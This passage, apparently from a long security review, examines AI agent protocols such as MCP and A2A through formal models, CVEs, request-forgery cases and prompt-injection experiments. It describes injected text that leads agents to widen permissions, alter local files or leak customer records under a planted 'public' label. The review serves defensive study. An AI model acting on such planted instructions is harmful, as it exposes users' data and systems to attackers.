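Even this finding depends on how one reads the requirement to sanitize output. MCP places that requirement on servers, not on the SDK, so the results for the reference servers are better evidence than those for the SDK. The November 2025 MCP tools page doesn't define "sanitize", and a server that removed every instruction from a web page would also remove legitimate content, such as the steps in a recipe. The tests end at the server's output, so they show that planted text gets through but not that a model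 follows it.

The added rules vary in how much they ask. The one on audit logs, as Zheng and Zhang write it, is:

audit_count ≥ msg_count

The audit check requires every message to have at least one log entry at all times, and all five protocols fail it. A bank may well want such logs, but a protocol can reasonably leave that decision to the bank.

Some design gaps are nonetheless serious. The researchers consider the Agent Client Protocol's treatment of files the worst single-protocol result. The protocol lets a coding agent write to any path without requiring it to ask for permission. Hidden text in a code repository could lead the agent to change a script that Git runs at every commit, which would then run the attacker's code on the developer's computer. The specification has no MUST requirement forbidding this, but the attack would do as much damage as one that violated such a requirement.

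### Results for eight combinations

Zheng and colleagues model a combination by joining two protocol models with a bridge, the software that carries content from one protocol to the other. The bridge is often the agent itself. Each bridge has a list of permissions, such as writing to the language model's context, using a credential or reading a file. A counterexample shows which of these permissions made the attack possible.

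| Combination | Checks failed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 7 of 9 | Injected text expands an agent's permissions |
| Chained MCP servers | 5 of 7 | A client trusts a server it doesn't know about |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 of 4 | A request avoids a consent step |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 of 5 | The two protocols define authority differently |
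| Two federated A2A systems | 2 of 4 | Permissions grow as they cross between systems |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 4 of 6 | Injected text changes a local file |
| ANP and MCP | 3 of 4 | A verified sender supplies harmful text |
| ANP and A2A | 3 of 4 | A verified agent delegates too much |

In the chained case, a client calls one MCP server, which passes the request to a second. Text that an attacker plants at the second server reaches the client as the first server's answer, and the client has no way to check where the text came from. Zheng and Zhang consider chaining the riskiest pattern, partly because it is already the most widely deployed.

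A bridge between protocols can bypass consent in a similar way. If one protocol requires approval for an operation and another doesn't, the bridge can route the operation through the one that doesn't. The March paper describes the result as a confused deputy.

The main case in both papers combines MCP and A2A. Suppose the compliance firm's agent reads a supplier's website through an MCP server and then briefs the sanctions agent over A2A. The website contains hidden instructions to let the sanctions agent approve payments too. Nothing removes the instructions on the MCP side or limits the permission on the A2A side. The firm's agent decides internally whether to follow the instructions, and neither protocol requires a record of that decision.

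Zheng and colleagues argue that analyzing either protocol alone would miss this. It would miss the complete path, but analyzing A2A alone would still show that it fails the delegation check. If A2A enforced a limit on delegated permissions, the sanctions agent couldn't gain payment rights, whatever the website contained. This fix to one protocol would block the worst outcome, whereas in the Snyk example no fix to either server would prevent the theft of permitted files.

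Evidence from real software is also limited for combinations. The researchers tested only two of the eight combinations. For chained MCP servers, they ran four tests in software. For MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, they ran one test, which confirmed the injection, and inspected source code for the other four. The attack through MCP and A2A has been shown only as a sequence in a model.

### Missing owners and missing enforcement

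The June paper also examines who is supposed to apply each security control. It covers 35 responsibility records for four protocols, leaving out the Agent Communication Protocol. ANP's check of an agent's identity was the only control with both an assigned owner and enforcement in the SDK. No protocol assigned anyone to secure the bridge between chained MCP servers, between A2A agents, or between MCP tools and a coding agent.

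The same data complicate the claim that the main problem is a lack of ownership. For 18 of the 32 gaps the researchers recorded, the specification named an owner, but the SDK had no mechanism to help the owner do the job.

An SDK may lack a mechanism because the specification gives the task to the host. Zheng and colleagues tested SDKs and reference servers but no finished host application, so their consent findings don't show what users see. Hosts differ, and in another of Snyk's tests the code editor Cursor did ask for approval before a hijacked call. But the command began with a harmless request to list the user's storage folders, and the attacker's addition at the end was easy to miss.

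The case for an ownership gap is strongest where two companies' systems meet, because with A2A no single host covers the whole path. When two MCP servers are combined, one host connects to both and could block the flow of data between them, so the specification's existing principle could become a requirement. Companies connected through A2A would need common formats for identity, for where data came from and for what others may do with it. Zheng and colleagues call for explicit contracts of this kind and for someone responsible for enforcing them.

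### A test with live models

A formal model can show that text might influence an agent, but not how often a language model would act on it. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested one such path with four language models. Each model received a customer record through a local MCP server, then chose whether to send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. The records were otherwise identical but carried a confidential label, no label, or a label saying they were public and fine to share. A message counted as a leak if it contained an exact copy of a sensitive value, such as a name or an account number.

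Claude Sonnet 5 leaked data in 37 of 40 trials when the record was labeled public, compared with 5 of 40 when it had no label. With the label, GPT-5.6 Luna leaked in 10 of 40 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 40, and neither leaked without it. GPT-5.6 Terra never leaked. Sharing a record marked as public isn't necessarily a mistake, but it was dangerous here because the label was part of the record, so anyone able to edit the record could have added it.

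In an earlier experiment, the remote agent falsely claimed that somebody had already approved an action. No model requested a tool that would change anything in any of the 319 trials. Mahapatra doesn't treat this as evidence of resistance, because the setup may have given the models too little reason to act. Claude Sonnet 5, however, stopped in 95% of the ordinary trials but only 25% of those with the false claim, where it mostly made read-only calls instead. These results all come from ten invented scenarios and simulated servers, and the test for leaks couldn't detect paraphrases.

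### Small models and old versions

The formal models are small. The June model of A2A has four agents, three capabilities and eight messages, and Zheng and Zhang used two or three agents in March. The small size matters more when a rule passes than when it fails, because a rule that holds for four agents may fail for five. A violation found with two agents is still possible in a larger system.

Researchers decide what goes into a model, which is a more serious limit and one that A2ABreak's formal checks share. If they include an attacker who can expand permissions, and the specification has no rule against it, the checker will almost certainly find a violation, which mainly confirms that the rule is absent. Zheng and colleagues reply that reading alone can't show whether a bad state is reachable or give testers a sequence to replay. This is a good reason to use a model checker, but it makes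 the replays more important, and most of the combinations haven't been replayed.

The translation from prose also depends on judgment. In March, Zheng and Zhang acknowledged that people had to interpret the clauses. The later tool rejects records that cite nonexistent text or have the wrong format, but these checks don't establish whether an interpretation is right. The model of A2A is based on 17 clauses and has six transitions, while Lotfi and colleagues extracted 929 statements and built a model with 76 transitions. The projects count clauses differently, but the gap is large enough that the smaller model could easily lack a relevant safeguard.

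The March paper cites MCP's first version but may have used a newer text, because it discusses OAuth, which MCP adopted later, and extracts 37 clauses from MCP, as the June paper does. Neither paper covers MCP's July 2026 revision, which removed the opening handshake and sessions. The June finding on credentials that outlive a session is therefore now a concern about how long tokens last.

The researchers tested version 0.3.25 of the A2A SDK, which, judging by its number, predates the 1.0 release. The Agent Communication Protocol is no longer active, and the June paper describes it as archived. That protocol accounts for eight of the 35 specification-level findings and six of the 30 composition failures. Someone choosing a protocol today can set those aside, which leaves 27 specification-level findings and 24 composition failures.

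This work also weakens the claim Lotfi and colleagues made in A2ABreak in September 2026 that no study had analyzed any individual agent protocol at the level of its specification. Zheng and Zhang had done so for five protocols, including A2A, six months earlier, and the June paper did it again. A2ABreak still has a far more detailed model of A2A and a stricter full-compliance test. Its related-work section mentions neither paper, so the two projects seem to have concluded independently that A2A does too little to control authority along a chain of agents.

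## The case that the fault lies in implementations and deployments

Careless code or a server left open by its operator explains many attacks on agent protocols more simply than a missing rule or a missing owner does. On this view, MCP mostly needs better engineering around it. The maintainers lean the same way, and MCP's security guidance presents its list as attacks on "MCP implementations".

### Familiar mistakes in new software

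The best evidence for this view is the record of published vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a severity score of up to 10.

MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers during development, accepted input without verifying it, so an attacker could send crafted messages that ran code on the machine (CVE-2025-49596). Version 0.14.1 fixed this. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) cited the flaw in an information sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, as an example of a well-known weakness that returns when AI developers neglect basic security.

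Sometimes MCP's documents already contained the remedy for a flaw. In DNS rebinding, a web address leads a browser first to an attacker's site and then to a machine on the victim's network. The documents advise servers to defend against this by checking the Origin header, which names the website behind a request. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49089 · Google · Mcp Toolbox For Databases* (2026) reports that before version 0.25.0, Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases gave operators no way to check the host, and it gives the flaw a score of 9.4. The new version added a setting for permitted hosts, but operators have to fill it in themselves.

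A flaw that attackers have used fits the same pattern. On September 2, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an MCP flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for the first time, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). The flaw was in LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models. The login check on LiteLLM's MCP endpoint had a fallback that substituted an empty login record for a real one and let the request through.

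Deployment errors are easy to find too. CloudSEK, a security company, cites a survey by Knostic that found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and all of them showed their internal tool lists to anyone who asked. Some of those servers may have been meant for the public, which would pose little risk for a weather service, but exposing an invoice server this way would be a serious mistake.

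In most of these cases, developers could remove the flaw by editing one product, without waiting for a new version of MCP. Lotfi and colleagues' test for A2A is to attribute a flaw to the specification only if careful implementations would also have it, and these cases would not meet that condition.

### The same request-forgery flaw at five organizations

MCP servers that retrieve web pages are at risk of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into fetching an address for them. The model supplies the address, so anyone who can plant text in the model's context may be able to influence which address the server fetches. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes request forgery and token passthrough as "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging".

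Stanciuc's *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026) reported in October that five organizations had fixed this flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five instances. The disclosure for Google's server, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), dates from July 31 and lists no known exploitation.

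Google's Toolbox sanitized user input but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could supply a harmless-looking path that redirected the request to an internal machine. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a defense against DNS rebinding.

JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked each address against a list of approved domains, and the other fetched any address the caller supplied. The bank had adapted the component from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers.

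Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. He regards the five fixes as confirmation. But we would expect the same pattern if the fault lay in implementations, because request forgery is a common mistake in web software that unrelated teams make independently. The JPMorgan case is more informative because one server, under one protocol, contained both a safe tool and an unsafe one, so MCP didn't prevent the developers from making the unsafe tool safe.

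The remedies also need no change to MCP. Mohiuddin had set them out in June in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force under the name Syed (2026), which expired on December 3. A server should check the IP address that a web address resolves to at the moment of connection, because the IP address can change after an earlier check. It should refuse redirects or check each new destination in the same way. Operators should also restrict which machines the server can contact, in case its own checks fail.

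MCP has binding security requirements, contrary to the draft's claim. Its servers MUST validate tool inputs and reject tokens issued for other services. A fairer criticism is that the requirement to validate inputs is too general to help much. The guidance covers request forgery in detail, but mainly for addresses used during login, so JPMorgan's developers wouldn't have learned from it what to check in a documentation tool.

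"Careful engineering" is also harder than it sounds. On December 2, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed another request-forgery flaw, with a score of 9.2, in a community server called mcp-fetch-server. The server did check addresses, but the two functions that checked them were flawed. CloudSEK also cites a BlueRock Security analysis that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable to request forgery. When over a third of servers have the same kind of flaw, telling each developer to be careful is unlikely to be enough, and safer shared code would probably do more.

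Some of the shared code has been flawed. *MCP Security Research*, by felixbillieres, reports that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs looked up login details at whatever address a server supplied, without checking that the address belonged to that server. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate, which suggests someone else had found the problem first. The fault is in the code, but the protocol made it possible by having clients fetch an address supplied by a party they may not trust.

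### What the NSA blames on whom

The NSA's sheet, which draws on the November 2025 revision, includes harsh criticism of both the protocol and the people who use it. Most of its eight concerns involve both.

| Concern | What the NSA attributes to MCP | What it attributes to implementers and operators |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | No defined link between a session and an identity; no way to exchange role-based permissions | Many omit authentication, or don't distinguish reading from deleting |
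| Data formats | Validation of structured data left open | Permissive parsing that mixes code with other text |
| Approval | Consent that the protocol can't enforce | Approved servers can gain new abilities without a new prompt |
| Tokens and sessions | Optional authorization; no required rules for expiry or revocation | Insecure handling of details that the specification leaves open |
| Misconfiguration | No way to isolate services from one another | Simple servers deployed without restrictions and later given sensitive data |
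| Inconsistent behavior | – | The same message interpreted differently by different systems |
| Audit logs | Only basic guidance | Many keep no logs or very thin ones |
| Denial of service | Easy to exhaust resources if nobody manages them | Poor control over complex or repeated tasks |

The NSA concludes that MCP's security depends heavily on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". This supports the implementation view as a description of how MCP is secured at present, but it doesn't show that relying so heavily on implementers is a good arrangement. The NSA also calls MCP's design underspecified and asks for clearer specifications.

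The sheet's real-world examples are mostly failures of particular products. Some open-source agents ran arbitrary commands because they passed tool inputs along without checking them. GitHub's MCP server received blanket access to a user's repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private material into a public repository. The sheet also includes a tool-poisoning demonstration against WhatsApp.

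The nine recommendations are more practical than the diagnosis, and an organization can carry out eight of them without anyone else's cooperation:

- Choose maintained servers, and review their code before use.
- Separate public tools from those that handle sensitive data, and filter outgoing connections.
- Check every tool input against its expected format, range and context.
- Run tools in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible.
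- Treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it on.
- Log every tool call with its inputs and the identities involved.
- Keep an inventory of servers and patch them.
- Scan the organization's network for MCP servers that are open, outdated or unauthorized.

The ninth is to sign MCP messages and give them expiry times, so that nobody can alter or replay them. The NSA notes that developers can add signatures to MCP's message format with existing software. But a signature helps only if the recipient can find it and identify the right key. A company can arrange this between its own clients and servers, but those run by different organizations need a common standard. Exchanging role-based permissions poses the same problem, so better engineering at one company can't replace a protocol rule in either case.

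One of the NSA's complaints is out of date because MCP dropped protocol-level sessions in July 2026. That change didn't reduce the work for implementers. Gal Meiri of the security company Akamai argues that the revision leaves it entirely to developers to build critical security boundaries.

### How many of MCP's clauses are mandatory

Developers usually rely on an official SDK for their MCP code, so an omission in the SDK can reach every product built on it. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) examined whether ten official SDKs implement the specification's clauses. They argue that the omissions are more than programming errors, because MCP makes most of its rules optional to suit many kinds of agent.

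They counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 revision:

| Type of clause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MUST, without conditions | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST, under stated conditions | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and other non-MUST clauses | 138 | 50.2% |

Of the 275 clauses, 137 are MUST clauses, 59 of them unconditional and 78 conditional. Yang and colleagues treat the conditional ones as optional because a developer can avoid them by not using the relevant feature. On that count, 59 clauses (21.5%) are mandatory and the other 78.5% are optional.

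The main figures are correct, but the text has two small errors. It gives 49.8% as the share of clauses that are optional if every MUST counts as mandatory, but that is the mandatory share, and the optional share is 50.2%. It also dates the revision June 8 instead of June 18.

Their example of a conditional MUST is a bigger problem. They quote MCP as requiring servers that use HTTP to implement OAuth 2.0, but MCP only recommends that these servers follow its authorization rules, which are based on OAuth 2.1. This one error doesn't invalidate the count, but it makes MCP look stricter than it is on one of the most important security features.

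The 21.5% figure, by contrast, is too low, because a conditional MUST still binds everyone who meets the condition. The ban on token passthrough, for instance, applies only to servers that accept tokens, but those servers must obey it. Many security rules are conditional because they protect a particular feature. The share of clauses that a given product must obey therefore lies between 21.5% and 49.8%, depending on the features it uses.

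### What the official SDKs leave out

Yang and colleagues first converted each SDK into a common format so that they could compare code in ten programming languages. The format lists the SDK's functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. For each clause, a language model searched this list for functions that might implement it, then read only the matching code and checked whether the required action happened under the required condition. If its confidence was low, it tried new search terms, and as a last resort it searched the whole SDK. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87 in total.

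The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| SDK | Clauses missing | Of 59 unconditional MUSTs | Of 216 other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 18 (31%) | 62 (29%) |
| TypeScript | 82 | 20 (34%) | 62 (29%) |
| Python | 93 | 17 (29%) | 76 (35%) |
| C# | 98 | 22 (37%) | 76 (35%) |
| Java | 106 | 24 (41%) | 82 (38%) |
| Rust | 116 | 26 (44%) | 90 (42%) |
| Kotlin | 147 | 36 (61%) | 111 (51%) |
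| Ruby | 167 | 35 (59%) | 132 (61%) |
| Swift | 170 | 35 (59%) | 135 (63%) |
| PHP | 211 | 42 (71%) | 169 (78%) |
| Total | 1,270 | 275 (47%) | 995 (46%) |

In Yang and colleagues' data, the SDKs missed 47% of the unconditional requirements and 46% of everything else. This doesn't support their conclusion that developers tend to follow the mandatory clauses and skip the optional ones. Most of the missing clauses are optional only because most clauses in their scheme are optional. Changing SHOULD to MUST, as they recommend for a small set of important clauses, might therefore achieve little unless somebody also tests the SDKs.

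The paper's table also has arithmetic errors. It gives totals of 1,015 missing optional clauses and 1,588 implemented clauses, but its rows add up to 995 and 1,488. The PHP row accounts for 284 clauses, nine more than exist, and the text gives PHP's omissions as 202. These errors don't change the overall findings.

Three experts checked a sample of 40 of the tool's verdicts for each SDK, half of which reported a clause missing. They found that 14% of the reported omissions were wrong and that 13.5% of the clauses reported as present were missing. For the Python SDK, which received most of the later bug reports, 35% of the reported omissions in the sample were wrong.

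### From a missing clause to an attack

A missing clause can be harmless. In their second step, Yang and colleagues checked whether each omission would let an attacker control a message's content, its timing, or both. They classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable, so the test hardly separates dangerous omissions from harmless ones.

Their leading example is a missing notification in MCP's Python SDK. Under MCP, servers that announce support for change notifications SHOULD notify clients when their list of tools changes. The SDK has a function for sending this notification but doesn't call it when a tool is added. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could then change a tool's description without the client noticing. But whoever runs a malicious server controls its code and could suppress the notification under any SDK. The omission matters more for honest servers,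 whose clients may keep using an outdated list. To catch a hostile change, the client has to compare the new description with the one the user approved.

A second example is that the Python SDK has no setting for how often it sends "ping" messages. This example has the same weakness, because an attacker who wants to flood the other side would ignore such a setting. The maintainers gave the issue a low priority.

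The third example is much stronger. MCP clients MUST NOT send a server any token except one issued by that server's own login service. The Python SDK checked only that a token existed and hadn't expired, so it could send one server's token to another. Here the victim's software breaks the rule and the attacker benefits. The maintainers gave the report of this flaw their highest priority.

Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports in all:

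| Recipient | Reports | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Python SDK | 20 | 15 |
| Go SDK | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript SDK | 1 | 1 |

The maintainers marked five of the Python reports as high priority. They marked the five unacknowledged ones as duplicates of a planned project to test SDKs against the specification, and invited the researchers to contribute to it. The reports to individual SDKs left out how an attack would work, so the acknowledgments of those reports confirm only that behavior was missing, not that an attack would succeed. The acceptance rate may not hold for the other 1,200 or so findings, because the paper describes the reports as a random sample in one place and as a hand-written subset in another.

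Later flaws in the official SDKs make the general concern more credible. In September 2026, a flaw in the Python SDK allowed malicious servers to redirect a login and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fixed it. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) summarizes five security advisories that the project published for the TypeScript SDK on October 20. One flaw could deliver one client's responses to another client. Another made servers accept tokens issued for a different service, which MCP explicitly forbids. For three of the five, developers must also change their own code or settings after installing the update.

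These are implementation flaws, so they support the view that the specification's text isn't the main problem. They also change who is at fault, because the bookkeeper's software supplier can use the official SDK, follow its documentation and still ship a server that violates a MUST requirement in the specification. The SDK maintainers, who belong to the same project that publishes the specification, are best placed to prevent this.

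### The dispute over starting local servers

In April 2026 OX Security reported what it considers a critical flaw in that shared code. It concerns the stdio transport, in which the client itself starts a local server. A configuration entry names a program and its arguments, and the SDK runs that program with those arguments.

Cantina quotes the TypeScript code, which passes the named program directly to the operating system rather than through a command shell. This stops an attacker from adding a second command after a semicolon, but not from naming a different program. The SDK doesn't check that the program is an MCP server. ARMO, another security company, explains that if it isn't, the client reports an error only after the program has run.

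A configuration that determines what a computer runs is harmless while only the computer's owner can edit it. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX's research began with GPT Researcher, an application with a feature for adding custom stdio servers. If a stranger can reach the settings page for such a feature, they can choose what the machine runs.

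OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four routes to this result: open settings pages, ways around existing restrictions, prompt injections that alter a code editor's configuration, and malicious entries in server registries. The researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and got a harmless test entry into nine of eleven registries. They call the cause an "architectural design decision" in the official SDKs and estimate that it leaves up to 200,000 servers vulnerable.

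That estimate is a poor guide to how many servers an attacker could take over, because an attack also requires untrusted input to reach the configuration. OX lists ten CVEs, but two products share a CVE number, so only nine are distinct.

According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behavior "expected", the only word OX quotes from the reply. OX paraphrases the rest as saying that the stdio design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for sanitizing input. MCP had by then moved to the Linux Foundation, as Tom's Hardware notes, so the decision wasn't formally Anthropic's alone.

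Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* sets out the project's own position. A client and a local server may run with the same privileges, and the SDK doesn't protect either from the other. A malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and operators who want isolation must provide it themselves. The policy excludes reports of flaws that only let one side crash or stall the other. A flaw remains eligible if an attacker can reach the affected SDK code over a remote connection or escape a sandbox.

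This answer is sound for malicious servers, but many of OX's cases involve someone who is neither the client nor the server, such as a person who types a command into an open settings page. The policy's summary of the stdio boundary doesn't address whether the SDK should help applications keep such people out.

### What turns on "by design"

The maintainers and OX largely agree on what the code does and that the behavior is intentional. The maintainers treat the intent as a reason not to class the behavior as a vulnerability, while OX treats it as a reason to hold the designers responsible.

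If the behavior is labeled a flaw in the SDK, the SDK's maintainers issue one advisory and one fix, but if it is labeled intended, each affected product needs its own. When OX published its list of ten products, three had a patch, one had a warning, and OX listed the other six only as "reported".

The maintainers have the better case that the fault lies in applications rather than the protocol, although a default can be intentional and still be unwise. A client can't start a local program without running it. An application that lets strangers choose the program breaks an ordinary rule of secure coding, and would do so under any protocol. ARMO similarly notes that developers' machines have many other places where a configuration file can lead to running code.

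OX's stronger argument is that a safer SDK could protect many careless applications at once. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists the four changes it proposed, and they differ in value:

- **Run only servers declared in a manifest.** This would block commands typed into a form, unless the attacker could also edit the manifest.
- **Allow only approved programs.** OX's own findings show the limits of this. Upsonic, one of the ten products, had such a list, and attackers could get around it through the arguments of npx and npm, two approved programs that install and run other software.
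- **Require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using changeable arguments.** This would warn developers who hadn't noticed the risk. Applications built around custom servers would probably just switch it on.
- **Require registries to list only servers with signed manifests from verified developers.** This addresses malicious registry entries but does nothing for an open settings page.

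OX overstates its case when it says a single change would instantly protect every downstream product. The dangerous-mode switch is still worth having, since it would take little effort and wouldn't prevent any legitimate use.

OX's tests of code editors list Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but the attack succeeded without any action by the user only in Windsurf. MCP already requires clients with one-click installation to show the full command and wait for approval. OX's results suggest that another remedy would be to extend that rule to every new or altered entry for a local server, including one the agent itself has written.

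## Whether MCP's design makes attacks more likely to succeed

Many of the published vulnerabilities in MCP software come from careless code, but MCP's design could still make attacks easier against well-written products. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) argue in *Breaking the Protocol* that it does. In their tests, attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time against agents that reached their tools through MCP, and 26.4% of the time against agents that called equivalent tools directly. They conclude that the difference comes from MCP's architecture and that better implementations can't remove it.

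### The three alleged flaws

The paper analyzes "MCP v1.0", which it dates to December 2024. MCP has no such version, and the only revision at that time was 2024-11-05. Three more had appeared by January 2026, when the paper came out.

The first alleged flaw is that nobody verifies a server's capabilities. In the 2024 revision, the client and server began a connection by declaring which protocol features they supported. Maloyan and Namiot warn that a server could declare only resources and later send sampling requests, and their sample message shows a server declaring sampling. But in the Model Context Protocol's 2024-11-05 text, the client makes that declaration, and MUST do so if it supports sampling. The declarations also cover features, not permissions. If the poisoned currency converter's server declares that it offers tools, the declaration is true, and verifying it would not reveal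 the poisoning.

The criticism of sampling itself is partly right. A server can give its prompt the "user" role, which normally marks the user's own words, so the model may be unable to tell the server's prompt from the user's. The host can still identify the source because each of its clients is connected to a single server. But it is fair to criticize MCP for only recommending that users review these requests and for not telling hosts to show which server wrote the prompt.

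Maloyan and Namiot looked for such a label in Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue and found none. However, MCP's community-maintained list, *Example Clients*, doesn't show sampling support for any of the three, and an application without sampling has no sampling messages to label. The list is from 2026 and may not match the versions they examined, but their paper doesn't establish that any of the three handled sampling requests. MCP has since deprecated sampling.

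The third criticism, that MCP doesn't isolate servers from one another, is the strongest. The formal analysis of combined servers found the same gap. Maloyan and Namiot accept that MCP's designers wanted tools to work together, but they want users to be able to restrict how tools do so. An agent without MCP can have the same weakness if it puts the output of several tools into one context, so only a comparison of agents with and without MCP can show whether MCP makes the weakness worse.

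### The comparison with direct function calls

Maloyan and Namiot tested 847 attack scenarios. They took 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing collections of prompt-injection attacks, and added 137 of their own for sampling and for attacks that cross servers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with MCP servers for files, Git, SQLite and Slack, plus a deliberately hostile server that they wrote. For comparison, they had the agent call equivalent functions directly, without MCP. They kept the injected text and the prompting strategy the same and added a delay to the direct calls to match MCP's.

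| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling | – | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

With 847 scenarios, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's abstract is a less reliable summary of it, giving the increase as "23-41%", which omits the smallest difference and labels percentage points as percent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) correctly gives the range as 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points and limits the results to the setups tested. It also puts the MCP average at 53.7%, which is the plain average of the three rates that have a direct-call counterpart. Including sampling would raise it to 57.1%.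 The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at 52.8%.

Elsewhere Maloyan and Namiot say MCP adds only 7 to 15 points. They got that estimate by comparing their results with those in earlier papers, which is a weaker method because the earlier teams used other models and agents. For example, they compare their own 51.2% on InjecAgent with a published range of 24% to 48% for GPT-4, which isn't one of their three models.

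The larger problem is that the experiment doesn't identify a cause. A protocol can affect a language model only through the text the model receives. If MCP doubled the success rate, either the model received different text in the two setups or the surrounding software handled the model's calls differently. The paper's listed controls cover neither the full context the model received nor the software that assembled it. The results show that one MCP agent was easier to attack than one direct-call agent, but the difference could come from how the researchers built the two agents.

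The figures for attacks that cross servers are the hardest to interpret. The direct-call agent had no MCP servers, and the paper doesn't define what counted as an attack spreading from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the 41.6-point difference to MCP's lack of isolation, but functions that one program calls directly aren't necessarily isolated either.

The sampling attacks are more clearly linked to the protocol, since they can't happen without its sampling feature. They succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 58.3% of tests and against Llama in 72.1%. These rates matter only for hosts that support sampling, and they are weak evidence about hosts that follow the recommendation to let users review each request.

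### An earlier comparison that favored MCP

In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, using function calling (in which the developer defines the tools in each request to the model) and MCP. Overall, they found MCP safer. Six months later, Maloyan and Namiot incorrectly wrote that nobody had compared MCP with other ways of connecting tools.

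| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through planted text | 59% | 68.28% |
| The surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

MCP did better than function calling on software attacks because its tools run on separate servers. With function calling, an attacker could insert a new tool by intercepting requests to the model provider, whereas with MCP the attacker had to compromise a server. This advantage wouldn't help a user who installs a hostile server, which is the case that most concerns Maloyan and Namiot. The two papers differ partly because they assume the attacker has access to different parts of the system.

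Both teams found that attacks through planted text succeeded more often with MCP, but Gasmi and colleagues found a gap of only about nine percentage points. When they tested function calling on two cloud platforms, the success rates were 55.42% on Microsoft's Azure and 63% on Amazon's AWS. Changing the platform while keeping the same protocol therefore made nearly as much difference as using MCP.

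The paper also reports conflicting results for simple attacks, which use one technique against one target. One passage gives success rates of 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, while a later one gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. A nine-point gap in the same data is weak evidence that MCP makes prompt injection easier.

### The trade-off between isolation and task completion

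Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of MCP servers while an attacker controlled one of them. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, the attack spread to another server's operations 72.4% of the time. These results support connecting only the servers a task needs. They don't show an effect of MCP itself, because there was no matching test with direct calls, and adding tools gives an attacker more to work with in any agent.

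They then measured what isolation would cost:

| Data flow between servers | Success of cross-server attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking all data flow prevented most attacks, but the agent then failed more than a third of its tasks. It would keep a hostile currency converter from collecting the bookkeeper's invoices, but the agent could no longer send the amounts to any converter, even an honest one. Requiring approval cut successful attacks by about half and lowered task completion by only 6.8 points. Simply instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective, lowering attack success only to 47.2%.

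### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP, which has five parts:

- An authority issues each server a signed certificate listing its capabilities. Platform companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains would run these authorities.
- Each message carries an authentication code, computed with a secret key, that ties the message to the server.
- A timestamp and a single-use number prevent anyone from replaying old messages.
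- Sampling requests carry a label naming the server that sent them.
- By default, data can move between servers only if the user approves.

In the paper's tests, AttestMCP lowered overall attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, a small delay compared with the half second or more a model takes to respond.

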